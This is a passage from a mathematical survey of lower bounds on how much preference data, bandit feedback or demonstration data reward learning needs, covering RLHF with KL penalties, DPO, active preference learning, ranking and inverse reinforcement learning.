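$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

by repeating the rare-response example at $d/3$ equally likely prompts. Each prompt has three responses with separate features, so comparisons at one prompt reveal nothing about another. Response $a_3$ has reward zero and takes part in every comparison. Response $a_2$ has reward $1/d+\Delta$, while $a_1$ has either $1/d$ or $1/d+2\Delta$, so the choice between $a_1$ and $a_2$ is worth $\Delta$ in either direction. Only a share $2/\Lambda^2$ of each prompt's comparisons involve $a_1$.

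This makes $2^{d/3}$ hard instances, one for each way of setting the $a_1$ rewards. The loss is an average over prompts, which suits Assouad's lemma. Two neighbouring instances differ in the reward of $a_1$ at one prompt, where about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ comparisons involve it. With the Bradley-Terry constant $\frac18$, their KL divergence is at most

$$\frac{6n}{d\Lambda^2}\cdot\frac{(2\Delta)^2}8=\frac{3n\Delta^2}{d\Lambda^2}.$$

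If $\Delta$ is of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, this stays constant, so every policy gets a constant fraction of the prompts wrong and loses $\Delta$ on each. Zhu and colleagues use the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality to bound total variation in terms of KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality gives a slightly better bound here, $0.10\,\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$.

Reaching suboptimality $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $d\Lambda^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, so coverage that is ten times worse requires a hundred times as many. The upper bound still has the factor $1/\gamma$, which is 9.5 if reward gaps reach 2 and 150 if they reach 5, so the two bounds can be far apart when some comparisons are lopsided. The theorem is also stated for $n$ at least of order $d\Lambda^2$, but in the proof the rewards are shown to stay in the allowed class only for $\Delta<1/(6d)$. With the proof's choice of $\Delta$,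 this condition requires more than $12d^3\Lambda^2$ comparisons.

### Comparisons drawn from a base policy

The model being fine-tuned usually generates the responses that people compare, so the responses it tends to produce determine the coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a lower bound for this case. The learner receives $n$ pairs of responses drawn from a base policy $\pi_0$, with Bradley-Terry labels, and must recover the target policy, which maximizes an objective that includes a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$.

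Their hard instances have one prompt and $d$ responses, which the target policy uses about equally often. Let $\theta$ be the list of log-probabilities under the target, up to a constant, and suppose that the same list for the base policy can differ from $\theta$ by up to $B$ in total. For every estimator, up to constant factors, the worst cases satisfy

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_1\ \gtrsim\ d\sqrt{\frac{e^B}n},\qquad \mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\ \gtrsim\ \min\Bigl(\frac{e^B}n,\frac1{d^2}\Bigr).$$

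The factor $e^B$ is the coverage of the worst base policy at this distance. For example, with $d=100$ and $B=10$, the base policy can give one response a probability of 99.6% and each of the others about 0.0045%. Then 99.1% of the pairs compare the most likely response with itself. Among 100,000 pairs, each of the other responses appears in about nine, too few to estimate its score well.

The proof uses the Yang-Barron method, the covering form of Fano's method from the earlier density example. Kim and colleagues also measure the distance between policies in other norms. With Euclidean distance, the exponential becomes $e^{\sqrt2B}$, but the bound on the parameter error no longer grows with $d$. The worst base policy at a given Euclidean distance rarely produces one particular response, so only that response's score is hard to learn.

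Two earlier bounds, which Kim and colleagues attribute to Foster and colleagues (2025) and Xie and colleagues (2025), also grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. They apply to any learner that starts from $\pi_0$, even one that collects data as it goes. In their two-response example, the base policy almost never produces the better response. If that response has probability $e^{-10}$, it is absent from 10,000 pairs 40% of the time, which leaves the learner with no evidence about it. The number of samples needed is roughly the coverage of the target policy. For offline learners, the $e^B/n$ rate adds a description of how the error falls once the better response has appeared often enough, which these bounds don't provide. A learner that draws new pairs from its updated policy can improve its own coverage and do better than the offline rate.

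### Why a KL penalty can change the rate

The lower bound for suboptimality falls like $1/\sqrt n$, while the one for the KL divergence from the target policy falls like $1/n$. The difference comes from the penalty. Suppose we value a policy by

$$V_\eta(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

so that a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. For each prompt, the best policy $\pi_\eta$ chooses a response with probability proportional to $\pi_0e^{\eta r}$. Substituting this formula into $V_\eta$ gives the loss of any other policy exactly:

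$$V_\eta(\pi_\eta)-V_\eta(\pi)=\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\eta).$$

When the errors are small, using an estimated reward $\hat r$ in the same formula gives a loss of approximately $\frac\eta2$ times the variance of $\hat r-r$ over the responses. With good coverage, the squared error in the reward is of order $d/n$, so the loss is of order $\eta d/n$. Without the penalty, the policy switches completely from one response to another as soon as their estimated order changes. The loss is then the whole gap between their true rewards, which is of the same order as the error rather than its square.

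The lower bound changes in the same way. Take two responses that the base policy chooses equally often, with a reward gap of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. A policy that still chooses each half the time loses $\frac1\eta\log\cosh(\eta\varepsilon/2)$ in both cases, and no policy has a smaller total loss over the two. For small $\varepsilon$ this loss is about $\eta\varepsilon^2/8$. Le Cam's method with $n$ comparisons then gives a lower bound of about $0.074\,\eta/n$, compared with $0.25/\sqrt n$ without a penalty. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta=1$, these are 0.0000074 and 0.0025. But when $\eta\varepsilon$ is large, $\log\cosh$ is nearly linear and the loss is close to $\varepsilon/2$ again. Since $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the faster rate begins only once $n$ is well above $\eta^2$.

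In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), Zhao and colleagues prove the general lower bound. For small enough $\varepsilon$, reaching a regularised suboptimality of $\varepsilon$ takes order

$$\frac{\eta\,\log N(\varepsilon)}\varepsilon$$

observations, where $N(\varepsilon)$ is the number of rewards needed to cover the class to within $\varepsilon$. For linear rewards, $\log N$ grows in proportion to $d$, and Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, cite the result as a $d/n$ lower bound for fixed $\eta$. Their own upper bound is $\eta d/n$ up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for the cost of privacy. It assumes that no candidate policy makes a response more than a constant number of times as likely as the base policy does.

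Zhao and colleagues also give a two-stage sampling strategy whose sample complexity is of order $\max(\eta^2D^2,\eta/\varepsilon)$ times the logarithm of a covering number, where $D$ measures how poorly the base policy covers the class. Poor coverage therefore raises the minimum amount of data, but it no longer multiplies the $1/\varepsilon$ term, which dominates when $\varepsilon$ is small. This doesn't contradict the offline bound of Kim and colleagues, which applies when every pair comes from the base policy.

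The faster rate applies to the regularised objective, which is a less demanding target than expected reward alone. With two equally likely responses, a reward gap of 0.2 and $\eta=1$, the regularised optimum chooses the better response only 55% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.09 below the maximum however much data the learner has. A weaker penalty reduces this shortfall, which is at most $0.28/\eta$ for two equally likely responses, but increases the estimation loss, which is of order $\eta/n$. Balancing the two requires $\eta$ of order $\sqrt n$, and the total loss is then again of order $1/\sqrt n$.

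### Fitting a reward or fitting the policy

The formula for the regularised optimum also allows engineers to skip the separate reward. Solving it for $r$ gives

$$r(s,a)=\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi_\eta(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}+c(s),$$

and the constant $c(s)$ cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and fits the policy to the comparisons directly. If each response is a single choice with reward $\theta^\top\phi$, the policy and the reward have the same parameters and the same likelihood. Neither approach then needs fewer comparisons.

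*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how generating an answer token by token can create a gap between the two methods. In the paper's task, an answer has two tokens. The reward of the first token depends on $d$ features, of which only $k$ have non-zero weight, and the reward of the second depends on a single known feature. A reward model only has to find the $k$ non-zero weights. The policy's first-token probabilities also have to account for the expected value of the second token. That value depends on the base policy and can depend on all $d$ features, so the policy's weights can be dense even though the reward's weights are sparse.

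Shi and colleagues construct an instance of this task in which a reward estimator that searches over all sets of $k$ features has a squared error in the data semi-norm of order $k\log d/n$. For the DPO parameters, they prove a lower bound of order $d/n$ once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof fixes the weights for the second token, which reduces the task to a single choice, and then applies the sparse rates of Yao and colleagues. Shi and colleagues say their theorems don't directly extend to three or more tokens.

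With the earlier values $d=2{,}048$ and $k=92$, the two rates differ by a factor of about 3, ignoring constants. The practical estimator, which penalises the absolute values of the weights, has a guarantee of only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. This is below $d/n$ only when $n$ is less than $d^2/(k\log d)$, and the DPO lower bound doesn't apply at sample sizes that small. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the practical estimator at any sample size.

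For the final policy, the bounds are of order $\sqrt{dk\log d/n}$ for the exhaustive search and at least $d^2/n$ for DPO. Ignoring constants, they separate the methods only while $n$ is between about $d^2$ and $d^3/(k\log d)$, or between 4 million and 12 million comparisons in the example. The comparisons also contain just as much information for a DPO learner, because a learner who knows the base policy and the sparsity could fit the sparse reward and calculate the policy from it, as two-stage RLHF does. The $d/n$ bound can therefore only hold for learners that treat the policy's weights as an arbitrary dense vector.

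With unlimited data, sparsity no longer matters, but two-stage RLHF and DPO can still differ if the reward class or the policy class is too simple. Shi and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF does at least as well when the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class lacks the optimal policy. DPO does at least as well in the opposite case. In a small experiment, they train GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model predicts the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data become scarcer. This agrees with the direction of the theorem but doesn't show that sparsity is the cause.

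### How much reward a set of comparisons can buy

The suboptimality bounds compare a policy with the best one available. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead bound the gain over a policy that ignores the rewards. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent Gaussians with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The learner sees $n$ comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the prompt or the rewards, and then picks a suitable response. If its policy has an average KL divergence of at most $K$ from the uninformed one, then

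$$\text{expected gain}\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pn)\}} .$$

The bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, and for both noiseless and Bradley-Terry labels.

The two terms have separate proofs. The logarithmic term comes from the number of responses compared. The comparisons involve at most $2n$ responses, so on average at most $2pn$ of them suit the prompt. Every other response still has expected reward $\mu$, so the gain is at most the expected maximum of roughly $2pn$ Gaussians, which gives the logarithm. For the KL term, a standard entropy inequality limits the gain to $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every $t>0$. Setting $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

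When $p=0.01$, the gain is at most $3.26\sigma$ with 10,000 comparisons and $4.45\sigma$ with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by 37%. Moving the policy further than about 5.3 nats with 10,000 comparisons, or 9.9 nats with a million, doesn't raise the limit.

To come close to this ceiling, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2n}$ responses once and pick the suitable response with the most wins. For large $K$ and $n$, the gain is at least $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2n})\}}$ to leading order, so the upper and lower bounds eventually differ by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$. But with a million comparisons, $p=0.01$ and large $K$, this leading term is only $2.30\sigma$, about half the ceiling.

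The logarithm depends on the assumption that rewards are independent, so that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Linear rewards violate this assumption. If the reward were a single known feature multiplied by an unknown sign, a modest number of comparisons would determine the sign. The learner could then pick responses that nobody had compared, and its gain could keep growing with $K$.

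Aouad and colleagues test the formula on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They train smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Growth like $\sqrt{\log n}$ explains between 97% and 99% of the variation in the resulting gains and fits better than linear or square-root growth. The fit supports the formula as a description of this experiment, but because these models share features across responses, it doesn't prove that the ceiling applies to language models.

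## When the learner chooses what to observe

Unlike an offline learner, a learner that chooses its own queries can keep asking about a rarely compared response until it has enough data, and it can stop asking about responses that are clearly bad. In this setting, called adaptive sampling, each query depends on earlier answers. Lower bounds for adaptive learners require a different calculation of the KL divergence because the observations are no longer independent.

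### What adaptive queries break

Suppose an answer's true score is 0 and each rating adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma=1$. A learner asks for one rating, then asks for a second only if the first is positive. Half the time, the learner gets only one negative rating, which averages $-0.80$. The other half of the time, the first rating averages $0.80$ and the second averages 0, so their mean averages $0.40$. The expected mean rating is therefore $-0.20$, although each rating is unbiased. The number of ratings depends on their values, so we can't treat the data as $n$ independent draws or multiply the KL divergence of one rating by $n$.

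The likelihood still has a simple form. Let $x_t$ be the $t$-th query and $y_t$ the answer. Under reward $\theta$, the probability of the whole history is

$$\prod_{t}\,q_t(x_t\mid\text{earlier queries and answers})\;p_\theta(y_t\mid x_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the learner's rule for choosing queries. The learner doesn't know $\theta$, so $q_t$ is the same function under every reward. When we divide the probability under $\theta_0$ by the probability under $\theta_1$, all the factors $q_t$ cancel. The expected logarithm of what remains is

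$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_1)=\sum_x\mathbb E_0[N_x]\;\mathrm{KL}(P_{0,x}\|P_{1,x}),$$

where $N_x$ is the number of times the learner makes query $x$, and $P_{0,x}$ and $P_{1,x}$ are the distributions of its answer under the two rewards. This is the divergence decomposition. It also holds when the learner decides when to stop, as long as it stops eventually. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove a version for learners that move between states.

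In the example, the KL divergence between the distributions of a single rating under scores of 0 and 0.2 is 0.02. The learner asks for 1.5 ratings on average when the score is 0, so the total divergence from 0 to 0.2 is 0.030. The total divergence from 0.2 to 0 is 0.032, because the learner asks for 1.58 ratings on average when the score is 0.2. The average count is always taken under the first distribution, so a lower bound can use the average number of times the learner tries an option when nothing is special about it.

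### A bandit with K options

In a bandit problem, the learner chooses one of $K$ options in each round and sees a noisy rating of it. We start from a base instance in which every option has score 0. No matter how the learner divides its queries, at least one option receives no more than $1/K$ of them on average. If we raise that option's score a little, the distribution of the ratings the learner sees barely changes.

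Suppose the learner has to name an option whose score is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best, with failure probability at most $\delta$. In instance $j$, option $j$ has score $\varepsilon$ and the others stay at 0, so $j$ is the only correct answer. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the learner names $j$ in the base instance. It names $j$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ in instance $j$. Recording only whether it named $j$ cannot increase the KL divergence, so

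$$\mathbb E_0[N_j]\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}\ \ge\ (1-p_j)\log\frac1\delta-\log2 .$$

The right-hand side is a simple lower bound on the KL divergence between the two coins, obtained by replacing the entropy of the first with $\log 2$. The learner names only one option, so the $p_j$ add up to at most 1. Summing over the options gives a lower bound on the expected number of queries,

$$\mathbb E_0[n]\ \ge\ \frac{2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left[(K-1)\log\frac1\delta-K\log2\right],$$

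which is of order $K\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 options, $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, any learner needs about 45,500 ratings. Rating every option equally often and naming the one with the highest average succeeds with about 216,000. That simple method has an extra factor of $\log K$, which learners can remove by discarding the weaker half of the options in stages.

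Sometimes the queries themselves have a cost, as when a system shows users one of $K$ answers and wants them to be satisfied every time. Regret is the expected total reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with always choosing the best option. In instance $j$, with option $j$ raised to $\Delta$, the regret is $\Delta(T-\mathbb E_j[N_j])$. Since $N_j$ lies between 0 and $T$, its expectation can change by at most $T$ times the total variation between the base instance and instance $j$. By Pinsker's inequality, with $\sigma=1$,

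$$\mathbb E_j[N_j]\ \le\ \mathbb E_0[N_j]+\frac{T\Delta}2\sqrt{\mathbb E_0[N_j]} .$$

The average of $\mathbb E_0[N_j]$ over the options is $T/K$, and the average of its square root is at most $\sqrt{T/K}$. The regret averaged over the $K$ instances is therefore at least

$$\Delta T\left(1-\frac1K-\frac\Delta2\sqrt{\frac TK}\right),$$

and choosing $\Delta=(1-\frac1K)\sqrt{K/T}$ gives

$$\text{worst-case regret}\ \ge\ \frac12\left(1-\frac1K\right)^2\sqrt{KT}.$$

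For 100 options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 490. In the hard instances, one option is better than the rest by 0.099. Choosing at random would lose about 980, so no learner can avoid more than about half of that loss in the worst case.

### A bandit hidden in a tree of states

In a Markov decision process, the learner's actions also affect which situation it meets next. There are $S$ states, and in each one the learner takes one of $A$ actions, receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a random next state. An episode lasts $H$ steps. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues let the transition probabilities differ from step to step. Their learner plays as many episodes as it wants and then outputs a policy that should lose less than $\varepsilon$ in total reward per episode, with failure probability at most $\delta$. They prove that in the worst case the expected number of episodes is at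 least of order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta .$$

The hard instances are essentially bandit problems. The learner starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave it. It then moves down a tree, where each action leads to a different branch, and takes a final action at a leaf. That action leads to a good state or a bad state, where the learner stays until the end of the episode. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only after a fixed time, so leaving early brings no advantage. Every final action leads to the good state with probability $\frac12$, except for one action at one leaf and one step, which does so with probability $\frac12+\varepsilon'$.

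In an example with $H=30$, two actions and ten states, seven of the states form a tree with four leaves. If the learner can reach a leaf at any of 10 steps, it has $10\times4\times2=80$ choices of step, leaf and action, and the good state gives reward for the last 17 steps. With $\varepsilon'=2\varepsilon/17$, a policy that loses less than $\varepsilon$ must make the special choice more than half the time, so no policy can lose less than $\varepsilon$ in two of the instances. If $\varepsilon=0.5$, then $\varepsilon'$ is 0.059 and each episode in which the learner makes the special choice contributes 0.0070 nats. By the bandit calculation with $K=80$ and $\delta=0.05$, the learner then needs about 26,000 episodes.

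This also explains the power of $H$. The number of possible times and the reward that depends on the final step both grow with $H$. The larger reward makes $\varepsilon'$ shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon/H$, so the information per episode shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^2/H^2$. When the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner doesn't have to find the right time, and the bound drops to order $H^2SA\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. The same instances give a regret of at least order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ over $T$ episodes. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues credit earlier work with the regret bound but say that it had no complete proof.

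In these instances the learner knows the reward of every state, and the only unknown is which transition probability is slightly higher, so the bound doesn't measure how many episodes it takes to learn rewards. Suppose instead that the learner knows the transitions, that each step takes it to a random state with its own bandit of $A$ options, and that it observes each reward with noise of variance 1. To lose less than $\varepsilon$ per episode, it must lose less than $\varepsilon/H$ per step on average, which takes order $AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ observations for each state at each step. An episode provides one observation per step and the $S$ states share these observations, so the learner needs order $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, a factor of $H$ fewer than for transitions. Transitions take more episodes to learn because a single transition can decide the reward of all the remaining steps,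 so a tiny error in its probability can lose a lot of reward, whereas each reward affects only one step.

When a language model writes an answer token by token, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. Engineers know these transitions exactly, so they can't use the $H^3SA$ bound to work out how many human judgements they need.

### A two-point proof for uncertain transitions

Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, study a problem where transitions are the whole difficulty. The learner knows the rewards and wants the highest average reward per step in the long run. It receives $N$ samples of the next state for every state and action, but the real transition probabilities may differ from the sampled ones by up to $u$ in total variation. The learner is judged by its policy's worst case. Let $W_0$ and $W_u$ measure how much the starting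 state can matter under the best policy, without and with these changes. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimum total number of samples is

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\bigl(\min\{W_0,W_u\}+u\,W_u^2\bigr),$$

where the second term applies only when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $uW_0$.

A simplified version of their two instances shows where both terms come from. The learner has two actions in a decision state. Each leads to its own reward state with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves the learner where it is. A reward state gives a reward of 1 per step and sends the learner back with probability 0.01, so the average reward is 0.5. We raise the probability of entry to 0.01083 for one action, which raises its average reward to 0.52. The two cases differ in which action this is. To stay within about 0.01 of the best average reward, the learner has to favour the better action. One sample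 of each action gives a KL divergence of 0.000067 between the two cases, so at $\delta=0.05$ the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality requires $N\ge23{,}900$ samples of each action.

Now let $u=0.1$. In the worst case, 10 percentage points of the probability of entry shift to a state with zero reward. To keep the worst-case probabilities at 0.01 and about 0.0108, the sampled probabilities must be 0.11 and 0.1108. The learner must still detect a difference of 0.0008, but the sampling noise has about ten times the variance around 0.11 that it has around 0.01, so the requirement rises to $N\ge227{,}000$.

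In general, the probability of entry is of order $1/W$ and the difference to detect is of order $\varepsilon/W$. The KL divergence per sample is then of order $(\varepsilon/W)^2/(u+1/W)$, so $N$ is of order $(W+uW^2)/\varepsilon^2$. The factor $SA$ in the theorem arises because Yang and colleagues assume that the learner draws $N$ samples for every state and action, including those that are the same in both instances. A learner that could choose where to sample would sample only the two uncertain actions. To get a factor of $SA$ for adaptive learners, a proof has to use instances in which the special action is hidden among all the others, as in the tree.

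### Fano's inequality with interaction

The bandit decomposition used the expected number of tries in the base instance. Fano's method uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, bounding the mutual information by the average of $\mathrm{KL}(P_j\|Q)$, where the expected number of tries is taken under instance $j$. In that instance, a good learner soon finds option $j$ and may spend most of its queries on it. With the base instance as $Q$, the best general bound on the information is therefore $n\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$, the same as if the learner had always tried the right option. In the example with 100 options, Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound of only about 740 ratings, compared with 45,500 above.

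Chen and colleagues give a more general inequality that avoids this. Let $X$ be everything that happens, including the queries, the answers and the final output, and let $P_v$ be its distribution in instance $v$ for a given learner. We choose a prior over the instances, a loss level $\Delta$ and any reference distribution $Q$ for $X$. Let $s$ be the probability that the loss is below $\Delta$ when we draw the instance from the prior and $X$ independently from $Q$. Chen and colleagues describe this $X$ as "ghost data", because it has nothing to do with the true instance. If the learner's real loss is below $\Delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and $s\le1-\delta$, then

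$$\mathbb E_v\bigl[D(P_v,Q)\bigr]\ \ge\ D\bigl(\mathrm{Bern}(1-\delta),\mathrm{Bern}(s)\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin with heads probability $p$. Here $D$ can be the KL divergence in either direction, total variation, the squared Hellinger distance or any other member of the family called f-divergences.

The proof extends the earlier comparison with a blind guess. The blind output now comes from $Q$, and success means a loss below $\Delta$.

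The older methods follow from particular choices:

| Result | Instances | Reference $Q$ | Divergence | Ghost success $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fano | $M$, equally likely | Their average | KL | At most $1/M$ |
| Le Cam | Two, or two mixtures | Their average | Total variation | At most $1/2$ |
| Assouad | Two halves of the cube, for each coordinate | Their average | Total variation | At most $1/2$ |
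| Bandit bound | $K$, each with one raised option | Base instance | KL from $Q$ to $P_v$ | At most $1/K$ |

Chen and colleagues derived the first three rows. Their version of Le Cam's bound has half the constant of the original theorem, because it counts a loss only when the loss reaches $\Delta$. The last row repeats the bandit argument but keeps the entropy term instead of replacing it with $\log2$, which raises the requirement for 100 options from 45,500 ratings to 58,200.

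The classical separation condition requires that no output be good in two instances at once. Chen and colleagues require only that $s$, an average over the prior and the reference, be small. The difference matters when the options share parameters. Suppose the learner picks a vector $x$ of length at most 1 and sees $\theta^\top x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where $\theta$ also has length at most 1. After $T$ rounds, any learner's final choice has a worst-case loss of at least order $d/\sqrt T$, so reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ takes at least order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Earlier general bounds of the two-point type gave only $d/\varepsilon^2$. Chen and colleagues attribute one factor of $d$ to exploration, since the learner must search for informative directions, and the other to estimating $d$ numbers.

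They also use the inequality to describe which bandit problems anyone can learn in finitely many rounds. They measure difficulty by the fractional covering number, which is the inverse of the chance that the best guess made without observations is good enough in the worst instance. For $K$ unrelated options, it is $K$. Their lower bound on the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the covering number, while their upper bound grows with the covering number itself. For 100 options with scores between 0 and 1 and noise of variance 1, the lower bound is only three rounds. The lower bound is useful for establishing whether learning is possible, but is far too weak for planning how many rounds to run.

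### Which pairs are worth a label

The comparison designs considered earlier fixed the pairs in advance. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, let the learner choose each pair from a pool after seeing the previous labels. Each pair has a known vector of feature differences, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner has to name the better answer in every pair with failure probability at most $\delta$. Let $\theta$ be the true reward and $\theta'$ any reward that reverses at least one pair. A reliable learner must give different outputs under the two, so the divergence decomposition gives

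$$\sum_i\mathbb E_\theta[N_i]\;\mathrm{KL}(P_{\theta,i}\|P_{\theta',i})\ \ge\ \log\frac1{2.4\,\delta},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of labels for pair $i$. The smallest total $\sum_i\mathbb E_\theta[N_i]$ that satisfies this for every $\theta'$ is a lower bound on the expected number of labels. It differs from a minimax bound because it applies to each reward $\theta$ separately and is small when $\theta$ is easy. A learner could beat it at one $\theta$ by always giving the answers that are right for $\theta$, but the bound covers only learners that are reliable for every reward.

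Zhao and Jun propose an algorithm with a guarantee whose leading term matches this bound up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the largest gap in the pool. That constant is about 1.2 if the largest gap is 2 and 19 if it is 5. The guarantee also has other terms. Before the main phase, the algorithm collects warm-up labels, and their formula requires well over 100 million of them for 100 features. The problem from the start of this section also arises in the main phase, because their confidence bound for the final reward requires pairs that were chosen without using their labels. The algorithm therefore has people label all the pairs again after it has chosen them.

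Zhao and Jun's second algorithm is much simpler. It always asks about the pair whose confidence interval extends furthest past zero, on the opposite side from the estimate. Once a pair's whole interval is on one side of zero, the pair gets no more labels, even if the interval is wide. They compare this algorithm with a method that always picks the pair with the widest interval. If one of $d$ unrelated pairs has a gap of $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1, the simple algorithm needs order $d+1/\varepsilon^2$ labels and the widest-interval method needs order $d/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

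That result compares only two algorithms, so some other fixed design might do as well. We can check this for 100 unrelated pairs when the learner knows that every gap is at least 0.1 in size. A fixed design must include enough comparisons for the case where every gap is 0.1. An adaptive learner can instead keep comparing each pair until one item has won 77 more times than the other. With a gap of size $g$, the wrong item reaches that lead first with probability $1/(1+e^{77g})$, so the chance of any mistake among the 100 pairs is below 5%.

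| True gaps | Fixed design, equal numbers | Adaptive, average |
|---|---|---|
| 99 gaps of 1, one of 0.1 | 431,000 | 18,000 |
| 100 gaps of 0.1 | 431,000 | 154,000 |

Adaptivity cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 24 in the first case because the learner soon finishes with the 99 easy pairs. In the second case every pair is equally hard, and adaptivity cuts the number only by a factor of 2.8, because the learner can stop early when the votes happen to be clear. The argument behind Zhao and Jun's lower bound, restricted to gaps of at least 0.1, gives a lower bound of 1,980 comparisons in the first case. This bound is loose partly because each alternative reward reverses one pair, so it doesn't account for the 100 separate chances for a mistake.

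The saving also depends on the goal. Choosing the wrong answer in the close pair lowers the reward by only 0.1, so a learner that tolerates a loss of 0.2 could skip that pair. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should get such fine distinctions right, and their bound accounts for all of them.

They test the simple algorithm on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, using a linear reward on features from a frozen Gemma 2 model. The algorithm predicts held-out preferences more accurately than five other ways of choosing pairs, averaged over 50 runs. Each pair in this dataset has one recorded label, so asking again would return the same answer. The experiment therefore tests which pairs are worth labelling once, but it can't test the repeated questions the theory relies on.

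### Active ranking

Lower bounds for ranking use the same change of reward. *Fair Active Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Gorantla and Ahmadian, 2024) cites an earlier bound of order $\frac d{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac d\delta$ for $d$ items, which applies when the learner only has to keep every item's error below $\varepsilon$.

Gorantla and Ahmadian want the errors to be shared fairly among groups of items. They combine the errors within each group by an $\ell_p$ norm and then combine the groups by an $\ell_q$ norm. If the learner doesn't know the groups, it needs at least order

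$$\frac{d^{\,1+\max\{2/p,\,2/q\}}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, and an existing algorithm achieves this up to a factor of $\log(d/\delta)$. With $p=q=2$, this is $d$ times the requirement for the largest error alone. Many small errors now add up, so each item has a smaller tolerance. In their construction it is $\varepsilon(4/d)^{1/p}$, or $\varepsilon/5$ for 100 items and $p=2$. The lower bound covers only learners that treat items the same way whatever their labels.

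Recovering an exact order shows how little adaptivity can help when every decision is close. Take $d$ answers with evenly spaced Bradley-Terry scores, and let $g$ be the gap between neighbours. Swapping the scores of two neighbours changes only the comparisons that involve at least one of them. If $N_i$ is the number of comparisons that involve answer $i$, the KL divergence is at most $\frac{g^2}4\,\mathbb E[N_i+N_{i+1}]$, and a reliable learner needs this to be at least $\log\frac1{2.4\delta}$. Each comparison involves two answers, so adding up the $d-1$ possible swaps gives

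$$\mathbb E[n]\ \ge\ \frac{d-1}{g^2}\log\frac1{2.4\,\delta}.$$

For the earlier example of 100 answers with scores from $-1$ to 1, any adaptive learner needs at least 514,000 comparisons at $\delta=0.05$. Comparing every pair equally often required at least 1.9 million. When the range of scores is fixed, $g$ is of order $1/d$ and the adaptive bound is of order $d^3$, so choosing the pairs can remove at most the factor of $\log d$ from the fixed design's $d^3\log d$. Without noise, it reduced the number of comparisons from order $d^2$ to order $d\log d$.

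## Inferring rewards from demonstrations

So far, every observation has been somebody's judgement of an outcome or the result of trying an action. Demonstrations only show what an expert did. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which this behaviour is optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the approach by observing that people are uncomfortable describing their goals but much more comfortable demonstrating what they believe is right.

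### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose there are two states, left and right, and two actions, stay and switch. After each action, the expert receives the reward of the state they end up in. The expert always switches when on the left and stays when on the right. This behaviour is optimal under any reward that is at least as high on the right as on the left. The right could be better by 1 or by 0.001, or the reward could be zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. The demonstrations have the same distribution under all three rewards, so the KL divergence between them is zero and Le Cam's lower bound doesn't shrink with more data.

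The ambiguity matters if we use the reward in a new situation, though not if we only want to copy the expert. Suppose there is now a penalty of 0.5 for switching, and the learner has one move left, starting on the left. Switching is better than staying by 0.5 if the gap is 1, but worse by 0.499 if the gap is 0.001. Any policy's losses in the two cases add up to at least 0.499, so its worst-case loss is at least about 0.25, however many demonstrations the learner has seen.

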